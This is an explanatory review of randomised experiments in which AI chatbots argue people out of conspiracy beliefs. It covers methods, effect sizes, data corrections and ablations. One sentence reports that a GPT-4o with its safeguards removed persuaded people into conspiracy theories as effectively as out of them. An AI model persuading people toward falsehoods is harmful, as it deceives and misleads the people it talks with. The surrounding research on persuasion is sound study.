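# Direct Argument and Gradual Engagement in AI Dialogue Experiments on Belief Change

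## What is being compared when direct argument is set against gradual engagement?

Direct argument and gradual engagement are two ways of trying to change another person's mind. In direct argument, the persuader openly disputes the person's view or argues for a different one, giving reasons and evidence. Gradual engagement is an umbrella term for conversation without confrontation, requests for only a small change of view, and persuasion spread over several conversations. Since 2023, researchers have run randomised experiments on both, with a language model (the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) as the persuader. The models have talked with people about conspiracy theories, policies, election candidates and groups that those people dislike. The researchers measured how far opinions moved and, in some cases, whether the change lasted.

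Only a few of these experiments tested both approaches, so comparing the two often means comparing numbers from different studies. Whether that comparison is fair depends on what "gradual" means in each study and on how the researchers arrived at each number.

### The dispute among abolitionists

The disagreement is much older than AI. In the antislavery campaigns of the 1820s and 1830s, immediatists held that reformers should call slavery a sin and demand its end at once. Gradualists held that public opinion changes in stages and that reformers should keep pace with it.

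In *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition* (1824), the English Quaker Elizabeth Heyrick attacked the leaders of the British abolition movement from within. She thought that talk of gradual emancipation would "beget a gradual indifference" to emancipation itself, because strong feeling fades and every delay between recognising a duty and acting on it weakens the zeal that the cause needs. Seven years later in Boston, the editor William Lloyd Garrison launched his newspaper, *The Liberator*, with an editorial now published as *Letter from William Lloyd Garrison to the Public* (1831). He took back his earlier support for gradual abolition and denied that his harsh language was slowing emancipation. In a passage that reappears in *The Words of Garrison* (1905), he predicted that his plainness "will do more good, in the end, than a smoother mode", then added that he at least thought so.

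The American writer Catharine Beecher gave the fullest statement of the other side in *An Essay on Slavery and Abolitionism* (1837). She wrote that attacking a man as sinful for holding a prejudice is "the sure way to produce anger" and to strengthen the prejudice. Her model was William Wilberforce, who led the British abolition campaign in Parliament and made it a rule never to provoke an adversary. She thought people were more likely to respond to evidence when reformers treated them as honest and sincere. She objected to rebuke, which direct argument need not contain. A courteous chatbot that disputes a belief with facts follows only part of her advice.

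Beecher had addressed her essay to Angelina Grimké, an abolitionist from the South, who answered it point by point in *Letters to Catherine E. Beecher* (1838). Grimké argued that Wilberforce's early campaign had been "a complete failure" because twenty years of work had won only a nominal end to the slave trade. She credited emancipation in the British colonies to Heyrick's demand that it be immediate and complete. She took the anger that abolitionists provoked as proof that their argument was working, and cited Southern writers who admitted that some consciences had become uneasy.

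Each view includes an empirical claim. Immediatists hold that stating the whole case openly changes opinion more in the end, even if it angers people along the way. Gradualists hold that confrontation makes people more resistant and that patience is more effective. Beecher and Grimké could not settle this because they interpreted the same events, including Southern anger and the British success, as support for opposite views. A modern overview, Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The Abolitionist Movement*, credits immediatist agitation with Britain's abolition of slavery in 1833, but that too is a judgment about a single history, since nobody could rerun the British campaign with more confrontational leaders.

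Researchers can test part of the dispute with conversational AI. Human persuaders differ in skill, drift from their scripts and cost money by the hour, whereas a language model can hold thousands of conversations under the same written instruction to argue or to ask questions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers randomly assigned a model one of eight persuasion strategies for each political conversation with a British adult.

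An experiment that measures one listener's opinion after one chat covers only part of the dispute over immediate and gradual emancipation. Heyrick worried about indifference among the reformers' own supporters. George Bourne, another early immediatist, objected that asking for less gives away the principle, and wrote in Garrison's paper that gradual emancipation is "a virtual recognition of the right" to hold slaves (reprinted in The Liberator Files). The experiment addresses neither concern. Immediatism also involved more than argument. Heyrick thought that reason and eloquence had already been tried "to little purpose", and she urged her readers to stop buying West Indian sugar.

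### Three meanings of "gradual"

Beecher praised the British reformers for conciliating their opponents, starting with the points easiest to win, and advancing only as public opinion did. The AI experiments vary these three approaches separately.

Direct argument and gradual engagement differ partly in the manner of the conversation. A persuader can dispute what the other person says, or can listen, ask questions and tell stories. Deep canvassing is a long, non-judgmental conversation in which both sides exchange personal stories. Its manner is gradual, yet the canvasser may hope to change the person's mind completely in a single visit.

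Direct argument and gradual engagement can also differ in how much change the persuader asks for. Someone certain of a conspiracy theory might hear a case against the whole theory, or only a case that one piece of its evidence is weak. The persuader can still argue bluntly for the smaller change.

The last difference is time. A persuader can make the case in ten minutes or spread it over five conversations in a month, and each of those conversations could still be highly confrontational.

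People often confuse a partial result with all of these, but it describes the outcome rather than the method. *Garrison, William Lloyd (1805-1879)*, an encyclopedia entry, quotes his concession that however earnestly we urge immediate abolition, "it will alas! be gradual abolition in the end". He expected a partial result but still thought that demanding immediate abolition was the way to get it. Likewise, if a blunt argument in a chat lowers someone's belief from 80 to 70 on a 100-point scale, the method was direct even though the shift was small. The small shift is not evidence that a gentler method would have suited that person better.

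### How an experiment works

Participants first rate their belief or agreement, usually from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign each person to a persuasive conversation or a control group. Everyone repeats the rating afterward, and in some studies the researchers follow up weeks or months later.

Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything that could affect the second rating, including things that nobody measured. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), the three groups, with 1,500 participants in total, had similar average attitudes before any conversation (51.3, 49.6 and 49.3). Attitudes varied much more within each group, with a standard deviation of about 25 points.

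Those starting averages still differ by up to two points through chance alone, and the effect under study may be only a few points. Comparing final scores would include that chance difference in the result. Comparing changes in score can also mislead, because a group that happens to start low tends to rise anyway. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* gives a medical example in which a useless treatment looks harmful by one method and helpful by the other. The usual remedy is a statistical adjustment that, in effect, compares people who began at the same score.

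The choice of control group also matters. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), which crossed six AI models with twelve topics, the control group was a quarter of the participants, who chatted with the AI about travel. Half of the twelve topics concerned how people and chatbots interact, so just using a chatbot might have changed someone's view of them. If the control group had done nothing, the researchers could not have separated this effect from the effect of the discussion.

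### A worked example

Suppose, to invent a case, that 1,000 people believe their city is hiding the results of its water tests. The researchers admit only people who rate this belief at 60 or higher. Half of them talk with an AI that disputes the claim, and half chat with it about travel. The average ratings come out like this:

| Group | Before | Right after | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
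| AI disputes the claim | 80 | 66 | 70 |
| Chat about travel | 80 | 76 | 75 |
| Difference | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The treatment effect is the difference between the groups after the conversation, which is 76 − 66 = 10 percentage points. A percentage point (pp) is one unit on the 0 to 100 scale. The first group's 14-point fall is not the treatment effect, because the travel group fell by 4 points without any persuasion.

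The relative reduction is the effect divided by the starting level. A 10-point effect is a 12.5% reduction from a starting belief of 80 but a 25% reduction from 40, so the percentage can sound bigger or smaller than the effect in points, depending on where people began.

The standardised effect, d, is the effect divided by the spread of individual scores, which makes results on different scales comparable. If the effect is ten points and the spread is 20, d = 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. Among people not selected for strong belief, the spread might be 25, as in the transparency study, and the same ten-point effect would give d = 0.4. Selecting believers narrows the spread, which raises d even when opinions move no further.

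Papers also divide by different quantities when calculating d. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a study of about 50 people, reports an immediate effect of d = 0.181. But under the definition used here, its published averages (0.087 after a persuasive chatbot, −0.020 after a neutral one) and spreads (0.151 and 0.093) give a d of roughly 0.85. Comparing values of d across papers without checking the formulas can therefore be very misleading.

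Persistence is the share of the immediate effect that remains at follow-up. In the invented study it is 5 ÷ 10 = 50%. Someone who looked only at the first group would see a fall of 14 points, 10 of which remained at follow-up, and would report 10 ÷ 14 = 71%. For comparison, *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found that between 36% and 42% of the effect was still present after one month.

The same mistake is possible with real data from the moral values study. The effect is the difference between the treatment group's index of movement in the persuasive direction and the neutral chatbot group's. It grew from 0.107 right after the conversation to 0.128 two weeks later. The treatment group's index alone rose from 0.087 to 0.158, which could make the effect seem to have nearly doubled, but the neutral chatbot group's index also rose, from −0.020 to 0.030.

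Another risk with follow-ups is that the people who return may not be typical of those who started. If participants who resented the AI's arguments drop out, the effect will look more durable than it is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) checked for this in three of its studies. Return rates were the same whether people had talked with an AI or a human persuader, and the AI's advantage remained after correcting for uneven drop-out.

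All of these figures are averages, so ten points could mean that everyone moved by ten, or that one person in five moved by fifty and the rest did not move. An old-fashioned immediatist would see these as very different results.

### Why believers drift back without persuasion

The travel group's fall from 80 to 76 is an example of regression to the mean, in which people with extreme scores on one occasion tend to score closer to the average on the next. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who found that the children of tall parents are, on average, shorter than their parents.

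A belief rating reflects a person's settled view plus whatever pushed the answer up or down that day. A study that admits only high scorers therefore includes some people who were unusually credulous that day and excludes others who were unusually sceptical. Those chance influences do not repeat at the second rating. If the whole population averages 50, and two ratings by the same person correlate at 0.87 with the same spread both times, then people who averaged 80 at entry should average about 50 + 0.87 × 30 = 76 the next time, even if no one has persuaded them of anything.

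McCambridge, Kypri and McElduff (2014), in *Regression to the mean and alcohol consumption*, measured regression to the mean in 967 New Zealand students who completed a standard questionnaire about problem drinking twice, six months apart, and received no treatment. The average score rose by 0.98 points across all students, but fell by 1.15 among those who had first scored 16 or more and by 1.99 among those who had first scored 20 or more. A clinic that had enrolled only the heaviest drinkers and given them a leaflet could have credited the leaflet with this improvement. The researchers acknowledge that part of the pattern may be real, since student life might have increased drinking more among light drinkers than heavy ones. But the apparent improvement was larger at the higher entry threshold, as regression to the mean predicts.

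Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean*, showed that regression to the mean can look like social influence. Thirteen students rated 280 faces for attractiveness, and the experimenters told them that other students' ratings were on the screen but invisible. Half an hour later they rated the faces again. The standard analysis showed the students conforming to ratings they had never seen. The computer had tended to pair low first ratings with higher "group" ratings and high first ratings with lower ones, so ordinary drift towards the middle looked like conformity. When Yu and Chen compared only faces with matching first ratings, the effect disappeared.

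Random assignment solves the problem because, when the groups are large, the drift is about the same in both and cancels out when the groups are compared. This matters a lot for experiments on conspiracy beliefs, which need participants who hold the belief and therefore tend to select people with high scores.

### Putting both approaches in one study

A study comparing direct argument with gradual engagement needs at least two persuasive groups and ideally a control group. It also needs far more people than a test of one approach. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment has a good chance (80%) of detecting a difference if each group contains about 16 × (spread ÷ difference)² people. With the example's spread of 20 points, detecting a ten-point effect against a control group takes about 64 people per group. If gradual engagement has a seven-point effect instead of ten, detecting the three-point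 difference between the approaches takes about 710 people per group.

That is one reason such studies are rare, and why an AI that can hold any number of conversations is useful for them. But an AI that spends its turns asking questions has fewer left for evidence, so an instruction about manner can also change how much information the person receives. A difference between two groups shows which set of instructions changed people's beliefs more. To learn whether the manner or the evidence caused that difference, researchers need further experiments that hold one constant and vary only the other.

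## Can an AI that openly argues against a conspiracy belief weaken it lastingly?

Direct argument would be expected to work poorly against conspiracy theories, because a believer can treat any official rebuttal as part of the cover-up. Many psychologists also think that such beliefs meet a need for certainty, safety or control, which facts don't satisfy. Earlier attempts to prevent or reduce conspiracy beliefs had achieved little, with an average standardised effect of 0.16 in a meta-analysis of 273 results.

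Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), suspected a simpler reason for those failures. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, much of it wrong, and their evidence may differ a lot from person to person. A standard rebuttal misses most of this evidence. A language model can answer whatever a particular person brings up, so they had one argue with people who already believed a conspiracy theory.

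### The conversations

In Study 1, run in January 2024, American adults described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarised each theory in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100. The researchers meant to analyse data only from people who had named a genuine conspiracy theory, rated it at 50 or higher, and received an accurate summary.

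The researchers randomly assigned 60% of participants to talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. The model received each person's theory, their evidence for it and their rating of how strongly they believed it, and was told to "very effectively persuade" them to give up the belief. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. They exchanged three rounds of messages with it over an average of 8.4 minutes, and its replies often ran to hundreds of words. The other 40% talked with the AI about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

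Study 2 repeated the procedure in February and March with more people. The researchers disabled pasting to stop participants from using another chatbot to write their answers. They also defined conspiracy theories in neutral terms before asking participants for one.

The AI in the experiment argued directly but politely. Costello and colleagues later opened a public version called DebunkBot, and in *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) described his conversation with it about whether Covid-19 had leaked from a laboratory. Each of the first three replies began by thanking him or granting that he had a point. He found the tone "a little too faux-friendly" and the AI rather evasive, until he asked for the single most damaging piece of evidence against the leak and got the best answer of the conversation. The experiment could not show whether a chatbot that only asked questions would have done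 as well, because in no group did the AI try to change the same belief by gentler means.

### What a 20% reduction means

In Study 1, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the persuaded group than in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) of 13.8 to 19.7. In Study 2, the difference was 12.3 points, with an interval of 10.1 to 14.7. The widely quoted figure of 20% comes from the declines in the persuaded groups alone, which were 21.4% and 19.4%. Belief also fell in the control groups, by 1.0% and 2.9%. Subtracting these declines leaves about 20% in Study 1 and 16% in Study 2.

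A 20% reduction takes someone who starts at 80 down to 64. On the participants' scale, 75 meant "probably true" and 50 meant "uncertain", so this person has gone from fairly confident to mildly inclined to believe. Only people who started below 62.5 would end below 50.

Some participants moved much further than the average. In Study 1, 27.4% of the persuaded group finished below the midpoint, against 2.4% of controls. So talking with the AI about their theory moved about one in four people from belief to disbelief. But nearly 73% of the persuaded group still rated their theory at 50 or higher. Daniel Toribio-Flórez, a psychologist at the University of Kent, made a similar point in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversing with a chatbot helps to reduce beliefs in conspiracy theories* (2024). A person who drops from 95 to 85 has some doubt but still believes the theory.

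That is still a large effect for eight minutes. The standardised effects (d) were 1.15 and 0.79, several times the average of 0.16 in earlier studies. Part of the gap arises because this study admitted only believers, which raises d, while many of the earlier studies tested people who did not hold the belief.

### Ten days and two months later

The researchers surveyed the Study 1 participants again after ten days, when 631 replied, and after two months, when 529 did. Average belief in the chosen theory had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation at either point. The estimated change at two months was 0.03 points, with an interval from about −2.2 to 2.3.

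Almost a third of the participants had dropped out by two months, at nearly equal rates in the two groups (32.1% and 31.1%). In the persuaded group, those who left had started with about the same level of belief as those who stayed. When the researchers assumed that everyone missing had returned to their original belief, the effect was still 12.7 points. But they based that calculation on 14% of participants being missing, which is close to the loss at ten days and less than half the loss at two months. All the paper's evidence of durability comes from Study 1, since the researchers did not follow up Study 2.

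The conversations also affected belief in theories that the participant had not discussed. Study 1 participants rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. Average belief in the theories that did not match the participant's own fell by 3.1 points in the persuaded group and rose by 1.6 among controls. For those that the participant had believed at the start, the persuaded group's average fell by 9.4 points, but the controls' average also fell by 3.3, as regression to the mean would predict. The difference between the groups on these theories was still 5.3 points after two months.

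### People with the most invested in a theory

Among Study 2 participants who rated the theory as most important to their view of the world, the effect was 5.8 points, slightly under half the study's average, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.4. The AI probably weakened these people's belief, but perhaps hardly at all. The effect was 9.1 points among the tenth of participants who believed the most conspiracy theories. People with little trust in AI or in public institutions also changed their beliefs less than others.

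The subject of the theory made less difference. Belief fell by 10.6 points among participants who thought fraud had decided the 2020 presidential election, and by 11.8 points among those with theories about Covid-19.

"Entrenched" has a limited meaning here. Everyone in the sample had volunteered for paid surveys, and Costello and colleagues say that people active in conspiracy groups might respond differently. Some participants may also never have been very attached to their theory. John Kerr, a public health researcher at the University of Otago, noted in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2024) that a seven-month study of Australians and New Zealanders had found that some people's conspiracy beliefs came and went.

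### Whether the AI told the truth

If the AI had invented its evidence, the experiment would show only that people believe confident falsehoods. The researchers hired a professional fact-checker to examine all 128 claims in a sample of conversations covering the 11 main types of conspiracy theory. The fact-checker rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. The sample is small, so the real rate of false claims could still be around 2%, but the result rules out widespread fabrication.

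Accurate facts can still support a slanted conclusion. For Semafor's *Conversations with AI chatbot significantly reduced conspiracy beliefs* (2024), a reporter told the chatbot about Operation Northwoods, a real Cold War proposal to stage terrorist attacks as a pretext for war with Cuba. The AI agreed that the plan had existed, but argued that its never being carried out showed democratic oversight working. Costello told the reporter that this was not ideal. In the experiment, 1.2% of participants named a theory that is true, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme, and their belief did not fall significantly. There were too few of them to conclude much more.

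### The errors in the published data

In June 2026, *Science*, which had published the paper, attached an expression of concern to it. This is a warning about a problem the journal is still investigating, not a retraction. Phelan gave two reasons in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The paper's rules for including participants did not match those in the analysis code, and a code-merging error had added extra rows to the public dataset. These problems made it hard for others to reproduce some of the paper's exact values.

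The manuscript already contained inconsistent participant counts. It gives a total of 2,190, but the samples it reports for the two studies, 774 and 1,553, add up to 2,327. Subtracting the exclusions it lists for Study 1 leaves 753 people, not 774.

Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* (2026) reports that Costello and his co-authors had told the journal about the problems themselves the month before. They said their corrected analysis matched the original in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Costello told Retraction Watch that none of the findings would change, but declined to give details while *Science* was reviewing the new results.

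The corrected data came out on 29 September 2026 as a new version of Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. These are the changes in the number of people:

| | First reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, after screening | 774 | 748 |
| Study 2, after screening | 1,553 | 1,346 |
| Headline total | 2,190 | 2,044 |

The corrected total is 50 lower than the two corrected samples combined because it counts only people who rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The correction also uses ordinary standard errors for the main results, as the original code did. The manuscript had described "robust" standard errors, which allow for scores that vary more among some participants than others. This choice affects the confidence intervals but not the effects in points.

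In the summary of the corrected data, the reduction is still about 20% and still present after two months. The summary gives no new effects in points, because the authors put the full list of changed values in a separate archive with their code. The 16.8 and 12.3 points, and the other detailed results above, are therefore the original figures, and some of them may change. A total that is 7% smaller is unlikely to eliminate effects of this size, but that judgment depends on the authors' own reanalysis. As of early October 2026, there was no sign that *Science* had finished its evaluation or published a formal correction.

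### Repeating the experiment

New experiments are better evidence than a repaired dataset because they do not depend on it. Two used the same basic method on theories closely tied to prejudice or political party. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited Americans who believed at least one of six such theories, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues ran two studies before the 2024 election with conservatives who thought the 2020 election was fraudulent.

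| Experiment | People | Comparison group | Effect on the person's own stated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabb and colleagues | 1,224 | Chat about working from home | 13.1 points |
| Hopkins and colleagues, Study 1 | 1,170 | AI that disagreed without giving evidence | 2.4 points |
| Hopkins and colleagues, Study 2 | 598 | Chat about cats and dogs | 3.1 points |

The antisemitism study used a different model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its result was close to the original ones. It also supports the original explanation of why standard rebuttals fail. Only one participant made each of 60% of the claims supporting the "Great Replacement" theory (that a plot is under way to replace white populations), so no leaflet could have covered them.

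About five weeks later, 896 of the 1,224 participants returned. Rabb and colleagues estimated that 49% of the change remained, based on how well each person's immediate change predicted their change at follow-up. The persuaded group's average went from 82.3 to 67.4 and then to 70.3, so that group taken alone kept 80% of its initial fall. The 49% estimate is lower mostly because the control group's average also drifted down in the meantime, much as the travel group's did in the invented water-test study. The effect on belief was still significant when the groups were compared at follow-up.

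This result is weaker than the 2024 paper's, in which belief seemed not to recover at all. The difference may be smaller than it appears, because a test of whether belief has risen again can miss a narrowing gap between the groups if the control group's belief is falling. The conspiracy theories and participants also differed, so these two studies can't show how much of the contrast is real.

Believing an antisemitic theory less did not, on average, make people like Jews more. Ratings of Jews rose by less than one point relative to the control group, a difference indistinguishable from zero. But among the 266 participants who had started with an unfavourable view, they rose by 7.3 points. A month later, the difference between the groups was no longer significant in a direct comparison, though the sample was small by then.

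Direct argument had its weakest results in the election studies. Participants in the 2024 paper who had chosen the stolen-election theory moved by 10.6 points, whereas Hopkins and colleagues found effects of around three. A second set of estimates in their supplementary tables puts the effect on the person's own claim at about four points. One possible reason for the gap is that the earlier participants could name any conspiracy theory and chose this one, while Hopkins and colleagues recruited conservatives shortly before Donald Trump stood again, 87% of whom had voted for him in 2020. Giving up the belief may have been harder for these people. The supplementary tables cover only ratings taken straight after the conversation, so they don't show whether even a three-point effect would last.

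Costello, Pennycook and Rand helped write both of these papers as well as the original, which makes outside tests more valuable. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students at Dartmouth College had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. This is encouraging because Nyhan has no stake in the paper, but the report gives no sample sizes, effects or follow-ups, so it doesn't help settle how large the effect is. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI*, by a separate Dutch and German team (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), found that chatbots also lowered belief in conspiracy theories about health. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested the method on a conspiracy theory that was still forming, with 789 Americans in the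 days after the July 2024 attempt on Trump's life.

Dollman's analysis covers visitors to the DebunkBot website, who were not the participants in the original study, so it isn't a check on the original data, though it is sometimes treated as one. Among those who finished a conversation and let researchers use their answers, 61% ended less certain of their theory, 17% more certain and 23% unchanged. The site had no control group, so some of the 61% would have become less certain anyway, and the 17% don't prove a backlash, since ratings also rise by chance. The visitors were mostly white, highly educated Democrats, and some were clearly joking. The most common pair of ratings, at 9% of the total, was 100 before and 100 after. About a third of visitors refused to share their data, which Dollman regretted because people suspicious enough to refuse are the most important ones to include in a study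 of conspiracy beliefs.

### Did people say what the researchers wanted to hear?

By the end of the conversation, participants could easily tell what the study was about. An AI had argued against their theory for eight minutes, and then the survey asked them to rate the same statement again. Some may have lowered their rating to be polite or helpful, which psychologists call a demand effect. Random assignment does not remove this effect, because the control group, which discussed cats and dogs, got no hint that a lower rating was expected.

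Rabb and colleagues added a third group to test whether participants were just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. These participants were told that their belief had been identified as a dangerous conspiracy theory, but were given no evidence against it. Although the warning made the desired answer obvious, it moved them only about four points relative to the control group. The full conversation moved people 9.3 points further than the warning did, so even if the warning's whole effect was compliance, compliance would not explain most of the conversation's effect.

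The comparison is good but not perfect. People may give way to a courteous partner who has put effort into the argument but not to a one-line reprimand, and the reprimand may have annoyed some of them into holding firm.

In the second election study, Hopkins and colleagues told an AI to make clear that it thought the fraud theory was false, but to give no facts or reasoning. Belief that fraud had changed the result fell by 3.3 points relative to the control group, slightly more than the 2.8-point fall after the evidence-based conversation. Something other than evidence caused the larger fall, perhaps compliance or deference to a confident machine. On the claims that participants had written in their own words, however, the AI without facts had no effect (a rise of 0.1 points), while the one with evidence produced the 3.1-point fall. The two conversations ran on different models, which makes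 the comparison slightly less reliable. But the results suggest that people will change their answer to a general survey question more readily than they will give up a claim they wrote themselves, the kind of claim that the 2024 paper mainly measured. *Just the facts*, a follow-up experiment with eight versions and 1,297 participants, examined the role of evidence more closely.

A demand effect should also weaken over time. Someone who lowered their rating to please a chatbot has little reason to keep it low two months later, unless they remember their answer and want to look consistent.

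Behaviour would be more convincing evidence than ratings of belief, and Costello and colleagues tried to measure it. In part of Study 2, they had GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each participant's theory and asked the participant to sign it. But many of the petitions did not clearly oppose the theory. A person who believed that the government was hiding aliens might receive one calling for more openness about aliens, which a believer would happily sign. When other people rated 404 of the petitions, a majority of raters judged that the petition opposed the theory in only 49% of cases, and the researchers dropped the measure. That left only participants' statements about what they would do. Those who had argued with the AI said they were more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted the theory and to ignore or argue with its supporters, with standardised effects of about 0.4. They were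 not significantly less willing to join a protest in support of the theory, though few had been willing to start with. As with the ratings of belief, participants may have given some of these answers out of politeness.

### Whether evidence treats the cause

Costello and colleagues argued that their results call into question theories in which psychological needs are the main driver of conspiracy beliefs. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent who has helped to develop such theories, told Semafor that this argument misrepresents the theories and confuses the cure with the cause. A person might take up a conspiracy theory because the world feels out of control and later doubt it because the evidence is poor. We could not infer from that doubt why the theory had appealed to them, and the feeling could still be there.

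The sociologist Jaron Harambam of the University of Amsterdam went further in the same article, taking the modest change in deeply held beliefs as a sign that social and political factors matter more than facts. The figures partly support him, since most participants in Study 1 still leaned towards their theory or were at the midpoint, and those who considered it most important changed their minds least. But people may also hold a belief firmly because they have read a lot that seems to confirm it, rather than because they need it, and three rounds of messages will not address all of that.

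The 2024 paper partly answers Sutton, though it addresses a stronger claim, that people who want to believe will be almost impossible to persuade with facts. The AI mostly supplied evidence and alternative explanations and made little attempt to help anyone feel safer or more in control, yet belief fell. The paper concedes that psychological needs may still play a part in forming and maintaining such beliefs, which is close to Sutton's position. The experiment cannot distinguish between their views on this point because it began with people who already believed.

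Toribio-Flórez added that meeting people's needs, as well as arguing with them, might reduce conspiracy belief. That is a case for one kind of gradual engagement, and these experiments provide no evidence against it. But if an unmet need were the main thing sustaining belief in a theory, people who were argued out of it without that need being met should soon return to it or find another. In Study 1, over two months, their belief in the original theory stayed down and their belief in other theories fell slightly. Two months may be too short for a relapse, and a firmer test would also track people's sense of security and control.

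## What in those conversations changes people's minds?

When Costello and colleagues had an AI argue with conspiracy believers for eight minutes, the AI gave evidence, directed it at the reasons each person had written down, answered objections, and was polite. It was also a machine, which some people may regard as neutral. Any of these features could have lowered belief. Researchers can try to separate their effects by removing one and checking whether belief still falls as far.

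| If this explains the effect | The effect should shrink when |
|---|---|
| Evidence and reasoning | the AI tries to persuade without them |
| Fit to the person's own reasons | everyone reads the same facts |
| A polite, friendly manner | the AI is less friendly, or the person expects a debate |
| The back-and-forth | the person reads one message and cannot answer it |
| Trust in a machine | the person thinks a human is writing, or distrusts AI |

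The measure of belief might also have exaggerated the change. Participants rated their theory just after writing out the evidence for it, and the statement they rated often included that evidence. Someone who conceded that one detail was wrong could lower their rating while still believing in the plot.

### Eight versions of the same conversation

In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand randomly assigned believers to one of eight conversations with GPT-4. There were 1,290 participants according to the paper's current version, and 1,297 according to its first. The largest group, 333 people, had a standard conversation that closely followed the 2024 one, and each of the other groups had a version with one change. A minus sign in the last column means that belief fell less than in the standard version.

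| Version | Fall in belief (points) | Difference from standard (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 | |
| AI informs and does not try to persuade | 11.6 | 0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 | 2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| Participants know the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 | 0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
| Rated statement leaves out the person's evidence | 13.3 | 2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |
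| Participants rate the belief before giving evidence | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |
| AI may not use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |

Only the version without evidence did clearly worse. Neither change to the measurement made much difference, so the 2024 result probably wasn't an artefact of how participants rated their theories.

The other versions may still differ from the standard one. With groups this small, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about six or seven points, more than half of the effect. If expecting a debate reduced the effect by a quarter, the researchers could easily have missed it. They could say with some confidence only that none of the six seemingly harmless changes cut the effect by as much as half.

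The instructions for the AI without evidence prohibited counterevidence, alternative explanations and critical thinking, but required it to make clear that it thought the theory was false. It used analogies, stories and sympathy instead. In 91% of its opening messages, it acknowledged the feelings behind the belief and asked the person to think about those affected, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

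An earlier abstract of *Just the facts* called this version's result a null effect. In the current paper, the fall of 3.8 points is statistically significant, but this experiment had no control group, so part of the fall may be ordinary drift towards the middle. A control group in the paper's second experiment fell by 1.4 points. If drift was similar here, the stories and sympathy (or the AI's bare disagreement) accounted for two or three points of the fall. The warning without evidence in the antisemitism experiment had a similarly small effect.

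### What the evidence consisted of

Over the range tested, more evidence did not produce more change in belief. The AI told to be brief used about half as many words as the standard one (588 against 1,226 per conversation) and made a third fewer factual claims, but belief fell at least as much. It mostly cut the friendly remarks and kept the rebuttal.

The researchers also had GPT-4o rate the AI's opening messages in four of the versions for 16 persuasion strategies, which they sorted into five groups. Belief fell 4.9 points further for each standard deviation increase in factual rebuttal, and 3.2 points further for each standard deviation increase in citing sources and experts. Building rapport, telling stories and appealing to empathy made almost no difference. These are correlations, though, and an AI may write its best rebuttals against the flimsiest theories, which people might have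 given up more easily anyway.

Participants gave much the same explanation. Those whose belief had weakened mostly credited facts and logic that addressed their own claims, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. But people don't always know what changed their minds, and they may credit the facts because that explanation flatters them.

If the AI works by telling people things they haven't heard, it should work less well on people who have already heard many counterarguments. In the second experiment, it worked about equally well on them. This is weaker evidence against the idea than it seems, because participants were asked how many arguments they had heard, and the AI may have used different ones. People who said the earlier arguments were weak changed their minds less than others did. Perhaps they were harder to convince, or perhaps their friends had been right about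 the quality of the arguments.

Evidence doesn't have to be true to change people's minds. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed was as effective at raising belief in conspiracy theories as at lowering it.

### One message instead of a conversation

The second experiment in *Just the facts* tested the effect of the back-and-forth. The researchers assigned 903 believers to the standard conversation, a single message from the AI, or a chat about an unrelated topic such as firefighters. This time the model was GPT-5.2.

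Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 after the unrelated chat. Compared with the control group, the conversation had an effect of 13.1 points and the message one of 10.3. The message, which participants could not reply to, therefore had about 79% of the conversation's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%. The chance to reply might account for anywhere from none to about two-fifths of the conversation's effect.

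Although the experiment removed the conversation, the AI still wrote each message in response to the reasons one person had given. The experiment therefore can't show whether a well-argued message written for somebody else would have worked too.

### Whether the speaker has to be a machine

People who trusted AI more changed their minds more. When the researchers pooled this second experiment with the two from 2024, for a total of 2,594 people, the effect was 2.1 points larger for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI. But among people one standard deviation below the average in trust, the effect was still 10.7 points.

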